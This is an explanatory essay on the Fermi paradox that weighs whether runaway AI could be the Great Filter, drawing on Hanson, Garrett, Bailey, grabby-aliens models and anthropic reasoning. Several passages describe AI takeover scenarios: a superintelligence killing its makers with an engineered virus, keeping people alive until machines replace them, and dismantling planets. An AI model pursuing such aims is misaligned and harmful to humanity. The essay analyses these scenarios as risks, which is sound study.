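An AI that we cannot see in other galaxies could still have sent something to the solar system. No runaway AI has dismantled the planets or taken over the Earth. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that we would not be here if anyone had taken the Earth for their own purposes. But we could have missed a dormant 10-kilogram probe, even on the Moon. The sharpest images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show about half a metre of ground per pixel, so such a probe might not fill one pixel. Asteroids and the outer solar system offer far more hiding places.

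Some people think unidentified objects in our skies are alien craft. Crawford is not convinced, because only an assumption connects the sightings to extraterrestrials.

The Earth is a poor place to look for traces of ancient visitors. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that artefacts more than about four million years old are unlikely to be found, because erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust destroy them. If a probe landed at a random time in the planet's 4.5-billion-year history, the chance that it landed in the last four million years is less than 1 in 1,000. The Moon preserves a much longer record, and Crawford argues that searching it should be a priority.

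Crawford takes seriously the "zoo hypothesis" that advanced beings deliberately hide from us. He thinks the only real alternative is that such beings have always been very rare. He leans towards rarity because the zoo hypothesis, like Sagan and Newman's idea that probes bypassed us on purpose, would work only if all such beings agreed to it.

He also suggests a way to test for hidden visitors. Any industry in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some would drift into our solar system and settle in lunar soil, where scientists could look for grains of strange alloys about a thousandth of a millimetre across. An AI that kept its probes away from the Moon might still be unable to keep out its own dust, or dust from the civilizations it had silenced. If careful searches found no such grains, it would be less likely that large-scale industry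 had been common in the Galaxy, but a few small probes that left little debris could still have escaped notice.

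## Where could the Great Filter lie, and can AI be it?

If runaway AI is not hiding on a vast scale, the simplest explanation for the silence is that the Great Filter stops life nearly everywhere before it can spread through space. An early filter would make civilisations like ours rare, while a late one would let many arise but keep almost all of them from spreading. People often propose AI as the late filter because it might destroy the civilisations that build it.

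### The filter as arithmetic

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, begins with the fact that nobody has visibly colonised our part of the universe, although it contains about 10²¹ stars. He lists nine stages on the way to a civilisation that would do so, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. The right kind of star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
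3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

The expected number of expanding civilisations, E, is the number of sites multiplied by the chance of passing every step:

E = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here N is the number of sites, and each p is the chance that a site passes one step once it has passed all the earlier ones. If expansions start independently, the chance of none is exp(−E), as in Kipping's model. That chance is only 5% when E is 3, so E is probably not much more than one. With 10²¹ sites, the p values must then multiply to about 10⁻²¹ or less.

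Strictly, N should include only sites near enough and old enough for an expansion to have reached us or come into view. Hanson adds these up over our past light cone in his appendix. If expansions start at a constant rate, his sum gives the same result as Kipping's formula for a universe that isn't expanding, with fronts moving at the speed of light. If the fronts move more slowly, a weaker filter is enough. At a tenth of light speed, the filter would have to stop all but about one star in 10¹⁷, by Kipping's figures. If nothing can travel between galaxies, a filter that stops all but one star in a few hundred billion would explain why nobody has come here.

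The chances multiply, so if one step turns out to be easy, the others must be harder. If one star in a million reaches our stage, there would be 10¹⁵ civilisations like ours among 10²¹ stars, and each could have no more than about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of expanding. If only one star in 10²¹ reaches our stage, we can infer nothing from the silence about our chances from here.

In the worst case, the whole filter lies ahead. A mailing-list correspondent suggested this to Hanson, with dangerous AI as a possible cause. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: The Great Filter* that our chance of starting a wave of colonisation would then be only 1 in 10²⁰. Such a filter need not mean extinction, because a civilisation that survives for ever on its home planet also fails to expand.

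### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Because of this trade-off, Nick Bostrom hopes that space probes find Mars completely lifeless (*Where Are They?*, 2008). If life had started independently on two planets around the same star, it must have started on a huge number of planets across the Galaxy. The origin of life then could not be the filter, so the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

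To take made-up numbers, suppose someone thinks that a single step accounts for almost the whole filter. They give a 60% chance that this step is the origin of life, 25% that it lies between simple cells and animals with backbones, 5% that it lies between those animals and us, and 10% that it is still ahead. Finding independent microbes on Mars would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter is ahead from 10% to 25%. Finding the fossil of an independently evolved animal with a backbone would also rule out the second and raise that chance to 67%. Bostrom says such a discovery would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

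The argument works only if life on Mars started separately from life on Earth. Meteorites can travel between the two planets, and if a meteorite carried life between them, we would learn very little from Martian life about how often life begins. A lifeless Mars would be only mildly good news, since Mars may have been a poor place for life to start even if life starts easily elsewhere.

### The case for hard steps

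Bostrom looks for two signs that an evolutionary step was hard enough to be part of the filter. The step should have happened only once, which excludes flight, sight, photosynthesis and limbs, and it should have taken a very long time after the conditions for it were in place. The origin of life may pass both tests, and so may the change from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened once. The change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans was quick, so it is a weak candidate.

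The second sign is less informative than it looks. Hanson, building on work by the physicist Brandon Carter, gives the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks, one after the other, by trying numbers at random. The locks have between one and five dials, with ten numbers on each. The burglar nearly always fails, but on the rare occasions when all five locks open in time, the average times are as follows:

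| Lock | Expected time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

The average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. The last lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but it takes no longer to open when the burglar succeeds. A hard lock has almost the same small chance of opening at any moment in the hour, so in the rare successes the hard locks open at more or less random times. A hard lock's difficulty therefore determines how often the burglar succeeds, but has almost no effect on how long the lock takes to open when he does.

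The mathematics is simple if every step is hard. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T and must pass n steps, whose expected times τ₁ to τₙ are all much longer than T. The chance of passing all of them is approximately

(T/τ₁) × (T/τ₂) × … × (T/τₙ) / n!

and on the planets that succeed, the average gap between steps is T/(n + 1), however large the individual τs are. Evolution on Earth could therefore have passed several steps that would normally take a trillion years each, and the fossil record would look no different from one in which they normally take 50 billion.

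Hanson compares this model with the fossil record. He finds about five periods of roughly similar length between the cooling of the Earth and today, divided by four major changes: early life, large complex cells, a sudden increase in the pace of evolution (perhaps due to sex), and multicellular life. After allowing for complications, he settles on seven to nine hard steps, about 300 million years apart. The model also predicts that the Earth will stay habitable for about another 300 million years, which scientists can compare with forecasts for the Sun and the climate.

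The fit is weak evidence, because the model allows the gaps to vary by almost their average length. Most histories with a few scattered milestones would fit it about as well.

Nine hard steps could account for most of the filter. Hanson adds two more steps, getting the right planet and not destroying ourselves soon, and gives each a 1% chance. He calculates that the nine biological steps would explain the rest of the filter if they normally took about 30 billion years each. The formula above shows that 30 billion years is not quite long enough, because if planets stayed habitable for five billion years, more than 20,000 of the 10²¹ stars would still produce an expanding civilisation. Each step would have to take about 90 billion years. Nobody can measure this figure, and the correction is small enough that Hanson's conclusion still holds.

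Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues extended the timing argument in 2021. They applied a statistical model to the dates of the major transitions, including the late arrival of intelligence, and concluded that the expected transition times are probably longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. That would make intelligent life extremely rare.

In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps model. They suggested that the timing of evolution on Earth depended on environmental conditions rather than lucky accidents. Large animals need oxygen, so they couldn't have appeared before the atmosphere contained enough of it, even if they might have evolved easily afterwards. They also doubted that a step must be hard just because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages might have taken the same step and died out, or the first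 to take it might have prevented others from doing so.

Hanson had already accepted part of this. In 1998 he noted that complex cells became widespread around the time oxygen built up in the air, after iron in the oceans had finished absorbing it, and that multicellular life spread after the worst ice age in the planet's history. He replied that the hard step might have happened earlier, in a population too small to leave fossils. That is possible, but then we can't infer when the hard steps happened from the fossil dates, which were the evidence for the model.

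The challenge therefore removes much of the support that timing gives to an early filter, but it does not show that the early steps are easy. Nobody has seen life begin from nonliving matter, in nature or in a laboratory, and planets whose environments change in the right order may be very rare.

### Are we alone?

Most estimates of how many civilisations there are use the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the 1960s. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each system, the fractions of those that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People usually enter their best guess for each factor.

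In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that these best guesses create the paradox. Their simplest example has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, their product is one in a billion, and a galaxy with 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

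The two methods give different results because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of crowded galaxies raises it. In half the cases, the expected number is below about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the same method to the real equation. By far the most uncertain term is how often life begins, which depends on how much suitable material a young planet has, how long the conditions last, and how quickly the right molecules form by chance. The team took the typical rate to be one origin of life per habitable planet, which is optimistic, but allowed for it to be off by 50 orders of magnitude or more in either direction.

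The resulting average is 27 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Even so, there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These probabilities come before any evidence from searches. When Sandberg and colleagues added the evidence, the effect depended on what they took it to show:

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
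|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations around 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisations in the G-HAT survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is by far the strongest, but it depends on the assumptions that settlers would stay permanently and that we would recognise them. Lower figures would suit anyone who thinks that interstellar travel may be impossible or that dormant probes may already be here.

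The range of 50 orders of magnitude is also a judgement. To test how much their result depended on their choices, Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, and still found a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Mixing and matching other researchers' published guesses for each factor gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Even these lower figures are far too high for the absence of any sign of aliens to count as a paradox.

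Their method also suggests a filter before our stage. Suppose there are ten billion sites, the chance of reaching our stage is equally likely to be 1 or 10⁻³⁰, and the chance of expanding afterwards is equally likely to be 1 or one in a thousand. If reaching our stage were certain, there would be at least ten million expanding civilisations, so the empty sky rules that out. The two values for the later step remain equally likely. In the full model, too, the empty sky greatly lowers the estimate of how often life begins but at most roughly halves the estimate of how long civilisations last.

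Sandberg and colleagues therefore think the silence gives us very little reason to fear for our future. Their conclusion holds as long as the early steps are far more uncertain than the late ones. If the later chance in the example were equally likely to be 1 or 10⁻³⁰, the silence would raise the probability of a nearly impassable late filter from one half to two thirds. SIA also makes a late filter more likely, as the AI researcher Katja Grace has argued, because it favours theories on which many civilisations reach our stage.

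### AI as the late filter

A late filter has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches it. Bostrom points out that the fall of a civilisation like Rome's would not be enough, because a species that collapsed a thousand times and recovered could still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. He thinks the most plausible cause is a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them.

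Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, identifies AI as a possible filter by eliminating the alternatives. He rejects an early filter because we should assume Earth is typical of its kind. He considers climate change slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and fear of retaliation has so far discouraged their use. AI is harder to control, and people don't fully understand how it works.

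Earth may be an ordinary planet where something extraordinary happened, just as a lottery winner may have bought an ordinary ticket. Because of observation selection, our existence does not show that planets like ours usually produce intelligence.

Bailey recognises this kind of selection effect when he discusses natural disasters. Suppose a past disaster had a 50% chance of happening and would have left only a 10% chance of humans existing today. Among the worlds where humans exist, only 9% would have had the disaster. Our own past therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are. Bailey counts this as evidence against a natural filter, but it should count as evidence for one, because it implies that natural disasters stop more civilisations than our own history suggests. The same reasoning weakens his case against nuclear war as the filter, because anyone discussing how humanity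 survived the Cold War must live on a planet where it did.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that AI could be the filter because it advances much faster than space travel, which faces more physical obstacles. AI may surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. A civilisation would therefore face the greatest danger from AI while all its members still lived on one planet.

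Garrett describes two ways in which AI could end a civilisation. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups might put it in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a minor conflict into a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent AI might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. He estimates that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they begin using radio.

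He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for life and intelligence, the other factors multiply to 0.01 new civilisations per year, so the number at any one time is

N = 0.01 × L

where L is the average lifetime in years. If L is between 100 and 200, there are only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at any time, and we should not expect to pick up their radio signals.

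This explains the lack of radio signals but makes the lack of visitors harder to explain. A rate of 0.01 per year is one new civilisation every century. If the rate had been roughly constant for ten billion years, the Galaxy would have produced 100 million civilisations. Any of them, or its AI, could have reached us, even if that civilisation has since died out. On Garrett's figures, AI would have had to stop all 100 million or so.

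His proposed remedies raise the same problem. He calls for strict international regulation and faster settlement of other planets, so that a disaster on one would leave survivors on others. If these measures gave a civilisation even a 1% chance of survival, and one civilisation in a thousand tried them, about 1,000 would have survived. Settling other planets might not work at all against runaway AI, because an AI that could cross interstellar space could easily follow its makers to the next planet.

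### What happens to the AI afterwards?

The main objection to AI as the filter is that an AI that destroyed its civilisation could expand through space in its place. Garrett himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Robots in our solar system would be equally noticeable whether or not the civilisation that built them had survived.

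Katja Grace made this point in a 2010 blog post, "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), set out a simple version of the argument and recommended her post for a deeper treatment. He had noticed Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead of us cannot be an unfriendly superintelligent AI, "because that should be visible". Hanson's list of stages ends with an explosion of colonisation, whoever or whatever does the colonising, so an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads has passed through the filter.

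Lewis concludes that the popular belief that most of the filter lies ahead conflicts with the popular belief that expanding AI is the main threat to us. If most of the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage and then failed to produce expanding AI, so expanding AI is unlikely to be the main threat. If expanding AI is the main threat, few civilisations can have reached our stage, because their AI would be visible or would already have destroyed us. He adds that AI could still be very dangerous. For example, the chance that a planet produces intelligent life might be one in 10¹⁰⁰, and the chance that intelligent life survives its own AI might be one in ten.

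Al-Sibai, in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"*, quotes a warning from Bailey's paper that it might be unwise to send signals that an extraterrestrial AI could detect. The warning shows how easily people can overlook this conflict. An AI that threatens us from another star has outlived its makers and can act across interstellar distances, so it can't also be the reason nothing spreads.

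Some readers of Lewis's essay replied that AI might expand so close to the speed of light that nobody sees it before it arrives, and that observers exist only in places it has not reached. This could explain an empty sky, and the grabby aliens model develops a similar idea. But this view treats expanding AI as common, whereas a filter would make such expansion rare.

### Could AI destroy its makers and then fail?

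AI could be part of the filter if it killed its makers and then died out or never spread into space. This is most plausible if it acted while it still depended on its makers' power stations and chip factories, because it would not last long without them. Such an AI might still be able to start a nuclear war or design a lethal virus, by mistake or on somebody's orders. Garrett's first scenario, in which war destroys both the civilisation and its AI, is of this kind. The intelligence explosion would never finish, so no runaway AI would ever exist.

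A more advanced AI would be less likely to fail. It could foresee that it needed people and keep them alive until its own machines could replace them. It might learn to give itself the signal that it had reached its goals, which researchers call wireheading, and then lose interest in the outside world. But an AI that wanted this signal to last as long as possible would still have a reason to protect itself and gather energy. An advanced AI might also destroy itself in a physics experiment or a war between its copies, but it would be much harder to destroy completely if it had already spread to other stars.

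If an AI survived but stayed at home because it could never build a working industry around another star, the same obstacle would probably have stopped its makers too. The filter would then be the difficulty of space travel, and AI would have changed who was left on the planet but not how many civilisations spread.

For AI to be the Great Filter, all these failures have to happen in every civilisation. Suppose each civilisation has a 27% chance, a made-up figure, of building AI that destroys it and then fails. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that this happens to all of n civilisations is 0.27ⁿ. That is about 7% for two civilisations, 0.14% for five and two in a million for ten. For the 100 million civilisations implied by Garrett's figures, it is a decimal point followed by almost 57 million zeros. For AI to have an even chance of stopping all of them, each civilisation's chance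 of any other outcome would have to be no more than 1 in 144 million.

The failure would also have to stop intelligent life from evolving again on the same planet. If an AI killed its makers but left other animals alive, a new intelligent species might evolve within tens or hundreds of millions of years and have another chance to pass the filter. An AI that made its planet permanently uninhabitable would prevent this, but one that killed its makers with a virus specific to their species would not.

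Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. There might be a general law that every mind which redesigns itself becomes unstable before it can cross interstellar space. Someone who thought there was a 27% chance of such a law would not raise 0.27 to any power, because if the law existed, it would stop every AI. AI's failure could then explain the silence however many civilisations there had been. But nobody has given a good reason to believe in such a law, and to explain the silence it would also have to stop AI that its makers kept under control and civilisations that spread without building runaway AI.

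Without a law of this kind, AI can account for only a small part of the filter. In the example with a 27% chance, it would reduce 100 expansions to 73 if all the other civilisations or their AIs went on to spread. If AI and its makers both perished in 999 cases out of 1,000, the number of expansions would fall by a factor of 10³. Hanson's argument requires a total reduction of about 10²¹, so the other steps would still have to account for a factor of 10¹⁸.

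## Do observers exist only where runaway AI has not arrived?

A Great Filter would explain the silence by making runaway AI rare. Runaway AI might also be common but missing from our surroundings, if no new civilisation can arise where it has taken over. Every young civilisation would then find its own galaxy untouched, whether runaway AI had filled 1% of the universe or 99.9%. Our untouched galaxy would be the result of an observation selection effect, so we couldn't treat it as a fair sample of all galaxies.

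This argument works only if observers like us no longer arise in the places the AI reaches, as Kipping assumes, though the AI need not destroy all life there. An AI that dismantled planets would certainly meet that condition. The small, dormant probes that Ivliev expects would not, because a new species could evolve among them without noticing them. In that case we might already live in a region the AI has reached, and observer selection would not explain why we haven't seen it.

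### Would we see a front coming?

Selection explains why no front has reached us, but we might still see one on its way. If a front starts at a distance d and moves at speed v, its light takes d/c to reach us and the front itself takes d/v, so the warning time is

d(1/v − 1/c).

A front moving at half the speed of light is visible from its destination for the second half of its journey, but one moving at 99% of the speed of light is visible for only the last 1%.

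Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, worked out how many fronts should be visible at any one time. The reasoning is simplest if space is not expanding. Of all the fronts that started T years ago, we could see those that began within a distance cT, but only those that began within vT have arrived. The smaller sphere has (v/c)³ times the volume of the larger one, whatever T is. If an average of one front has started in our past light cone, the average number that we could see but that has not yet arrived is therefore

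1 − (v/c)³.

This is about 0.88 at half the speed of light and 0.03 at 99%. The expansion of space stretches both spheres by the same factor, so Olson finds the same formula for the real universe.

The table shows what this means if an average of five fronts have started in our past light cone.

| | Half of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that should have arrived | 0.63 | 4.85 |
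| Chance that none has arrived | 54% | 0.8% |
| Average number visible but not yet here | 4.4 | 0.15 |
| Chance of seeing none from an untouched galaxy | 1.3% | 86% |

Very few galaxies escape the fast fronts, but most of those that do have an empty sky. With the slower fronts, about half of all galaxies escape, and nearly all of them have a front in view. Selection can therefore explain an untouched galaxy whatever the speed of the fronts, but it explains an empty sky only if fronts are very fast or hard to recognise. The fusion rockets in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would reach 80% of light speed. At that speed, almost half the fronts in our past light cone would be visible but would not have reached us yet.

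### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built this selection effect into a model they could fit to data. Their "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change every region they take over, and lose territory only to one another. Runaway AI that did the same would count as grabby. In the paper's simulations, civilisations start at random places that no earlier grabby civilisation has reached.

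The model has three parameters:

- **The power, n,** sets how steeply the rate of new starts rises over time. If life must pass n hard steps, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ. Earth offers about 5.4 billion years in which to pass them, so the average gap should be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion years that complex life has left suggest about four steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six, with a plausible range of three to 12.
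- **The birth rate** comes from today's date, which they treat as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations start. They argue that our date is informative even if we never expand. In the same way, someone on a strange planet could judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.
- **The speed** comes from the empty sky. In the model, fronts fill between a third and a half of the universe by the time a typical grabby civilisation starts. Slow fronts would therefore cover patches of sky much larger than the full Moon. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence very badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is over half.

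On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Given the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, they would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years.

Grabby civilisations probably expand faster than half the speed of light. At that speed, with six hard steps, more than three quarters of them would already see another when they started, so our empty sky would be unusual. At three quarters of the speed of light, with 12 hard steps, at least a quarter would see none.

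The model also offers an explanation for why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. If small stars are as suitable as large ones, and planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we would be among the earliest 1% of civilisations. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival, because they would have filled the universe by the distant future and nobody like us could arise then.

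A simpler explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, for example because flares strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if it rules out almost all such stars, and that life might take a very different path there than on Earth. If it does rule them out, little of the puzzle is left. With six hard steps and a ten-billion-year limit on habitability, we could still be among the earliest 10% or so, which is not very surprising.

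The deadline argument also relies on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues have challenged. If they are right, we cannot infer n from the dates in the fossil record, and we may not be early. Kipping left hard steps out of his model partly because of this criticism. The selection effect does not depend on hard steps, since it requires only that fronts exist and stop new civilisations from arising.

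A more basic problem is that the fit assumes that grabby civilisations exist. An empty sky might mean that fronts are fast or that there are none. Suppose someone initially gives fronts a 50% chance of existing, and thinks that if they do exist, only one young civilisation in four has an empty sky. After seeing our empty sky, they should be 80% sure that there are no fronts.

Assuming six hard steps, the model implies that for even one other civilisation ever to have existed in the Milky Way, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. For another to be active there now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one, even if quiet civilisations last a million years.

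### How full should we expect the universe to be?

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA. Kipping compares SSA with SIA in his own, simpler model.

He finds that we can infer very little from SSA about how full the universe is if the reference class contains only civilisations like ours, because all of them find themselves in untouched galaxies whether the universe is nearly full or nearly empty. An infinite universe would always have some gaps, however many fronts there were. If the reference class also includes minds in the filled regions, we have to explain why we are not among them, a problem that the physicist Ken Olum raised.

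SIA does favour some universes over others. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise at a rate proportional to the spawn rate, λ. The number of young civilisations is then proportional to

λ exp(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed of the fronts and how long they have had to spread. The first factor is the rate at which civilisations arise, and the second is the share of galaxies still open to them. In this formula, kλ is X, the average number of fronts that should have reached a given galaxy. The number of young civilisations is greatest when X is 1 and fronts have filled about 63% of galaxies.

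| Spawn rate, compared with the best rate | Galaxies filled | Young civilisations, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 1% | 2.7% |
| One tenth | 10% | 25% |
| The same | 63% | 100% |
| Three times | 95% | 41% |
| Ten times | 99.995% | 0.1% |

Under SIA, how full we should expect the universe to be also depends on how likely we thought each spawn rate was to begin with. If we give every order of magnitude the same starting probability, as Olson does, SIA makes the probability that X is below any value x equal to 1 − exp(−x), which is also the share of galaxies filled when X equals x. Every filled share is therefore equally likely, and SIA does not favor a universe close to 63% full. For example, the chance that fronts have filled less than 10% of galaxies is 10%, and the chance that they have filled less than half is 50%.

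Kipping brings in the multiverse because selection needs a range of spawn rates, and a single universe has only one. If there are many universes with different rates, some are nearly empty because they rarely produce civilisations, others are full, and most young civilisations live somewhere in between. He compares this with Steven Weinberg's 1987 argument, which used the same kind of reasoning and correctly predicted the approximate strength of dark energy. The comparison is generous, because the spawn rate of runaway AI, unlike the strength of dark energy, has never been measured.

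Kipping also considers counting moments of experience instead of observers, which takes into account how long a universe stays open to new civilisations. Where matter controls the expansion, a universe with a spawn rate 100 times higher becomes half full in a tenth of the time, but still produces ten times as many civilisations before then. This favours universes that fill quickly, in which fronts would soon reach any civilisation still untouched. He warns that the argument is rough because it leaves out the lifetimes of stars and civilisations.

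Kipping thinks SIA gives some support to the existence of fronts, because fronts would limit how many civilisations can arise and so reconcile SIA with the silence. He acknowledges that other solutions are possible, and a late filter would fit SIA equally well.

### What SIA implies about speed

SIA also implies we should probably see fronts unless they are very fast. Under Olson's assumptions, it makes the average value of X equal to 1, so the average number of fronts in view is 1/v³ − 1, where v is their speed as a fraction of light speed. That gives 999 fronts at a tenth of light speed, seven at half, and 0.03 at 99%. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − v³, which is above 50% for speeds below about 80% of light speed.

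These results hardly depend on when planets formed or how the universe expanded. Olson sees this as a possible reason for suspicion, because an assumption about observers is enough to narrow an almost unlimited range of spawn rates to about three orders of magnitude. Someone who accepts SIA could explain an empty sky by supposing that fronts are hard to see or that travel between galaxies is impossible. Olson finds neither explanation compelling and thinks SIA is the weakest part of the argument.

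Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, asked what SIA implies about the speed of fronts, before any evidence from searching the sky. Slow fronts leave more room for civilisations like ours, so SIA divides the starting probability of each speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who began by thinking that 10% and 90% of light speed were equally likely would then favour the slower speed by 729 to one.

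Seeing no fronts makes higher speeds more likely. If a complete search found none, we would multiply the probability of each speed by v³, which exactly cancels the effect of SIA, so our believer in SIA would again think the two speeds equally likely. Searches that might miss a front, including all those so far, cancel only part of that effect.

SIA also lowers our estimate of the chance that civilisations at our stage go on to expand. If we start out thinking a 1% chance and a 10% chance are equally likely, SIA makes the 1% figure ten times as likely as the 10% figure, because at 1% civilisations like ours can be ten times as common without filling any more of the universe. Seeing no alien civilisations does not reverse this, although Olson and Ord argue that our estimate should rise again if humanity develops the technology to expand.

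### Is a half-full universe too much of a coincidence?

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), argue that the universe is probably either nearly empty of technological civilisations or nearly full of them. They begin with an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined adding an unknown compound to many beakers of water. We should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if conditions happened to be so close to the threshold for dissolving that small differences between the beakers changed the result.

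Their model has a fixed number of sites, where civilisations appear and die out. Once the two processes balance, the occupied share is

F = r/(1 + r),

where r is the birth rate per empty site divided by the death rate per occupied site. If r is 0.001, civilisations occupy 0.1% of sites; if r is 1,000, they occupy 99.9%. Suppose r could lie anywhere between 10⁻³⁰ and 10³⁰, with the same probability for each order of magnitude. The chance that between 1% and 99% of sites are occupied is then only about 7%.

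Kipping and Lewis think the universe cannot be nearly full, because we observe silence and because Earth had no technological civilisation for almost all of its history. People who hope to find aliens therefore need r to fall in a narrow range, high enough for a search to succeed but low enough for us not to have noticed anyone yet. The 7% depends on how wide a range of r we allow, and rises to about 20% if the range is 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Kipping and Lewis reply that we have no good reason to set any particular lower limit, since the origin of life could be almost arbitrarily improbable.

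Kipping and Lewis see grabby aliens as one way the universe could be nearly full, since we would have to live in one of the remaining gaps. This fits poorly with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe looks much the same from everywhere on large scales. But randomly scattered gaps would leave the universe uniform on average, and selection would explain why we live in one. Kipping and Lewis add that astronomers would then do better to search very distant galaxies than nearby ones.

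Kipping later pointed out that the fine-tuning argument does not apply directly to expansion fronts. In his model with Lewis, a full universe is full of observers, but a universe full of runaway AI may contain none like us. Selection therefore rules out completely full universes, and nearly empty ones have few observers, so finding ourselves in a half-full universe would be much less of a coincidence.

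### Counting universes and counting observers

A rival argument uses the multiverse to explain the silence without any expansion fronts. Only a tiny share of possible universes have physical constants that allow stars, chemistry and life, and still fewer produce life often enough to have many civilisations. Most inhabited universes should therefore contain only one civilisation, so we should expect to be alone.

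The conclusion doesn't follow, because most civilisations might not live in the most common kind of inhabited universe. Suppose 1,000 universes contain one civilisation each and ten contain 1,000 each. About 99% of these universes have a single civilisation, but about 91% of civilisations live in the other ten.

Whether a typical civilisation is alone depends on how quickly universes become rarer as the number of civilisations in them, N, rises. Most civilisations can have company even if universes become rarer faster than N grows. For example, if the number of universes falls as 1/N², those with ten times as many civilisations are 100 times rarer. If N can be no higher than one million, about 61% of inhabited universes then have only one civilisation, but only 7% of civilisations are alone. If the number falls as 1/N³, 83% of inhabited universes have one civilisation, and 61% of civilisations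 are alone. Nobody knows how steep the real decline is, or whether a simple formula describes it.

Expansion fronts make the difference between counting universes and counting young civilisations even larger. If universes are equal in size and X is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁵, fronts fill less than 1% of the volume in about 65% of universes, more than 99% in 22%, and something in between in only 13%. If young civilisations arise in proportion to the spawn rate, as Kipping assumes, about 98% of them live in the 13% of universes that are partly filled.

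If all these universes exist, we should count civilisations under both SSA and SIA, because the observers in every universe are real. If only one universe exists and we don't know which kind it is, we should still count civilisations under SIA, but SSA with a reference class of civilisations like ours gives the same answer as counting inhabited universes.

We can infer little about whether we should see anyone, even from the larger count. A universe with 1,000 civilisations could be so large that none lies in another's past light cone. And if every universe is infinite, each inhabited one could contain infinitely many civilisations, so we would have to compare their number per unit of volume. Physicists have no agreed way to do that for universes that expand at different rates, which is the measure problem again.

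## Why do we live before an intelligence explosion and not after one?

Expansion fronts could explain why our galaxy is untouched, but they don't explain why we live in an untouched galaxy rather than a filled one. If runaway AI creates thinking machines wherever it spreads, those machines could vastly outnumber everyone who lived before it. A mind picked at random would then probably live after an intelligence explosion, although some minds have to live before one.

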